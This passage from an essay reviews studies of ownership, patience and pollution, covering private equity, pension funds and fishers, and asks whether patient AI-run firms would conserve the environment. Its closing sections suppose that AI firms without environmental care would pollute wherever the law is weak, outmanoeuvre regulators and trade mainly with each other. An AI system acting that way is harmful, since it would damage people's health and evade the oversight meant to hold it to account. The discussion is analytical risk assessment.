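- Chlond and Germeshausen (2025), in *Impacts of ownership changes on emissions and industrial production*, followed European facilities before and after they changed hands. Those that stayed open didn't change their emissions.

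### Law, reputation and values

Some owners pollute less because they expect to be punished. Bellon (2022), in *Does Private Equity Ownership Make Firms Cleaner?*, examined the chemicals used in 166,279 American oil and gas wells between 2010 and 2021. In states with stricter than average enforcement, private equity ownership cut the use of toxic chemicals by about 25% relative to other states. Investors who supplied money but had no control over management had no such effect.

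Bellon then looked at what happened when the law weakened. In 2015, the federal government issued a rule restricting fracking on federal and Native American land, but a judge blocked it in 2016 and the Trump administration withdrew it in 2017. On that land, companies owned by private equity increased their use of toxic chemicals by about 40% relative to their wells elsewhere. The version published in 2025 reports the same pattern, with less pollution where liability is high and more where it is low.

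A longer horizon might even have increased pollution. An early summary of Bellon's research reported that pollution rose only at companies whose investors were far from selling. Later summaries omit this result, so it deserves little weight.

Reputation is another reason to behave well, and a patient owner should care about it more than an impatient one. *ESG News, Future Cash Flows, and Firm Value* (Krüger, Derrien and colleagues, 2025) found that analysts cut their profit forecasts after bad environmental or social news about a company, mostly because they expected lower sales. Such news affected long-range forecasts more than other kinds of bad news did.

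But an owner who cares only about reputation needs to limit pollution only when someone is looking. Wei, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Believing*, used daily satellite data on Chinese factories and found that pollution fell during investors' visits because the factories turned up their pollution-control equipment while they kept producing.

To separate the effects of values and horizons, researchers need owners who plan equally far ahead but want different things. American public pension funds come close, since they all have to pay pensions decades from now. In *Influence without Activism*, Kahn, Matsusaka and Shu (2026) studied 29 of them, along with 5,241 industrial facilities belonging to 685 companies. They classed a fund as green if Democrats controlled it. As a check, they counted references to climate change in the funds' annual reports and found more in those of the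 green funds.

When green funds' share of a company rose by one percentage point, emissions from its plants fell by about 3% over the next four years. Emissions did not fall significantly when other pension funds bought more of a company. The funds' holdings changed partly because of state elections and the performance of their other investments, which had little to do with any particular plant. This makes it less likely that the green funds were just buying companies that were about to become cleaner.

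The comparison suggests that a long horizon isn't enough and that the owner's goals also matter. A one-point rise in green funds' ownership is large, though, because they held only about 0.9% of the average company. Power companies cut their emissions mainly by generating less electricity, and other companies may have generated more to replace it.

Values can also lead owners to accept a loss. *The Real Effects of Environmental Activist Investing* (2026) finds that companies targeted by environmental activists cut emissions by spending more on pollution control, but performed worse financially. Long-term pay, by contrast, improved both environmental ratings and profits. An owner interested only in long-run profit would probably have adopted long-term pay but not the extra spending on pollution control.

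### Patience and cooperation in the same people

Fishers who share a stock offer a more direct test, because researchers can measure their patience and observe how they fish. *A field study on cooperativeness and impatience in the Tragedy of the Commons* (Fehr and Leibbrandt, 2011) combined experiments with data on fishers who earned most of their income from open fishing grounds. Patience and cooperativeness were distinct traits, and fishers who had more of either exploited the grounds less.

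This is better evidence about individuals than the company studies, but the patient fishers could have been protecting their own future income, since a fisher who leaves young fish in the water may catch some of them later. The Zanzibar study also found the opposite pattern, with more impatient fishers catching less.

Kölle and Lauer (2018), in *Cooperation, Discounting, and the Effects of Delayed Costs and Benefits*, found in an experiment that people contributed much less to a group when only the benefits were delayed, and much more when only the costs were. The participants' own impatience explained part of the change, as did shifts in how much cooperation they expected from others and how willing they were to match it.

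Conservation often means giving something up now for a later benefit that goes mostly to others. Suppose four people can each give $1 to a project, and each gift pays all four of them $0.40 next year. The table shows how a gift's value today depends on whose benefits a person counts and on their discount factor, β.

| Whose benefits the giver counts | β | Value today of giving $1 | Gives? |
|---|---|---|---|
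| Only their own | 0.5 | $0.20 | No |
| Only their own | 0.9 | $0.36 | No |
| Everyone's equally | 0.5 | $0.80 | No |
| Everyone's equally | 0.9 | $1.44 | Yes |

In this group, a researcher would find that patience predicts giving, but patience makes a difference only to people who already care about the others. Someone who counts only their own benefits would value the gift at just $0.40, even if they were perfectly patient (β = 1).

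So even if patient people consistently did more for the environment, patient AI firms might not, because the pattern in humans could come entirely from people who care about others or about nature. Consistent with this, *Corporate social responsibility and insider horizon (2025)* finds that companies whose insiders have longer horizons behave more responsibly, and that the effect is stronger where long-term and socially responsible investors own more shares.

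### What carries over to AI firms

The results on secure ownership should apply fairly well to AI owners, because they don't depend on the owner liking nature. An AI firm with a secure share of a fishery would also gain from keeping the fish plentiful, as long as somebody wanted to buy them. But the oil results should apply too, so a firm that expected to keep its wells would have more reason to drill them.

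The private equity investors Bellon studied may be the closest human equivalent to a firm without environmental care. They have strong incentives to maximise profit and seldom have personal ties to the places where their companies drill. Their record suggests that such a firm would pollute less where the law made pollution expensive and more where it didn't. This is encouraging only if governments can detect the damage AI firms do and make them pay for it. A firm that could outmanoeuvre regulators, or operated where no state had power, would not face the same pressure.

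Reputation would probably protect even less. The analysts in Krüger and colleagues' study expected companies to lose sales after bad news, which happens only if customers care. But in Critch's production web, automated companies trade mainly with each other. A machine that buys steel might keep buying from a steelworks that had poisoned a river, unless it expected a fine or an interruption to its supply.

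Human owners also live on the planet they are damaging. *Firm Ownership and Pollution* (Kwok, Spiro and van Benthem, 2025) uses this fact in a theory of how much pollution shareholders will accept. As citizens, all owners benefit about equally from a cleaner environment, but those with more shares lose more profit by paying for it (Knowledge at Wharton, *How a Firm's Ownership Structure Dictates Its Pollution Footprint*).

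Suppose a factory can earn an extra 100 by polluting, but the pollution does harm worth 1 to each of 1,000 people, or 1,000 in total. Society would be better off without the pollution. Someone who owned the whole factory would gain 100 and suffer harm of only 1, so they would pollute. Someone who owned a thousandth of it would gain 0.1 and suffer harm of 1, so they would vote against polluting. In this example, a human owner opposes the pollution only if they hold less than 1% of the factory.

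This is a problem for the hopeful argument even when the owners are human, because selection for patience concentrates wealth. In Becker's steady state, the most patient household owns all the capital, so it would receive all the profit from polluting. The theory is hard to reconcile with the cleaner private firms in Shive and Forster's study if those firms had only a few owners, but it fits the cooperatives, which are owned by many customers.

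In this example, an AI firm that doesn't breathe the air, and doesn't care about anyone who does, suffers no harm from the pollution. It would vote to pollute however small its share, so dividing the factory among a thousand such firms would not stop the pollution.
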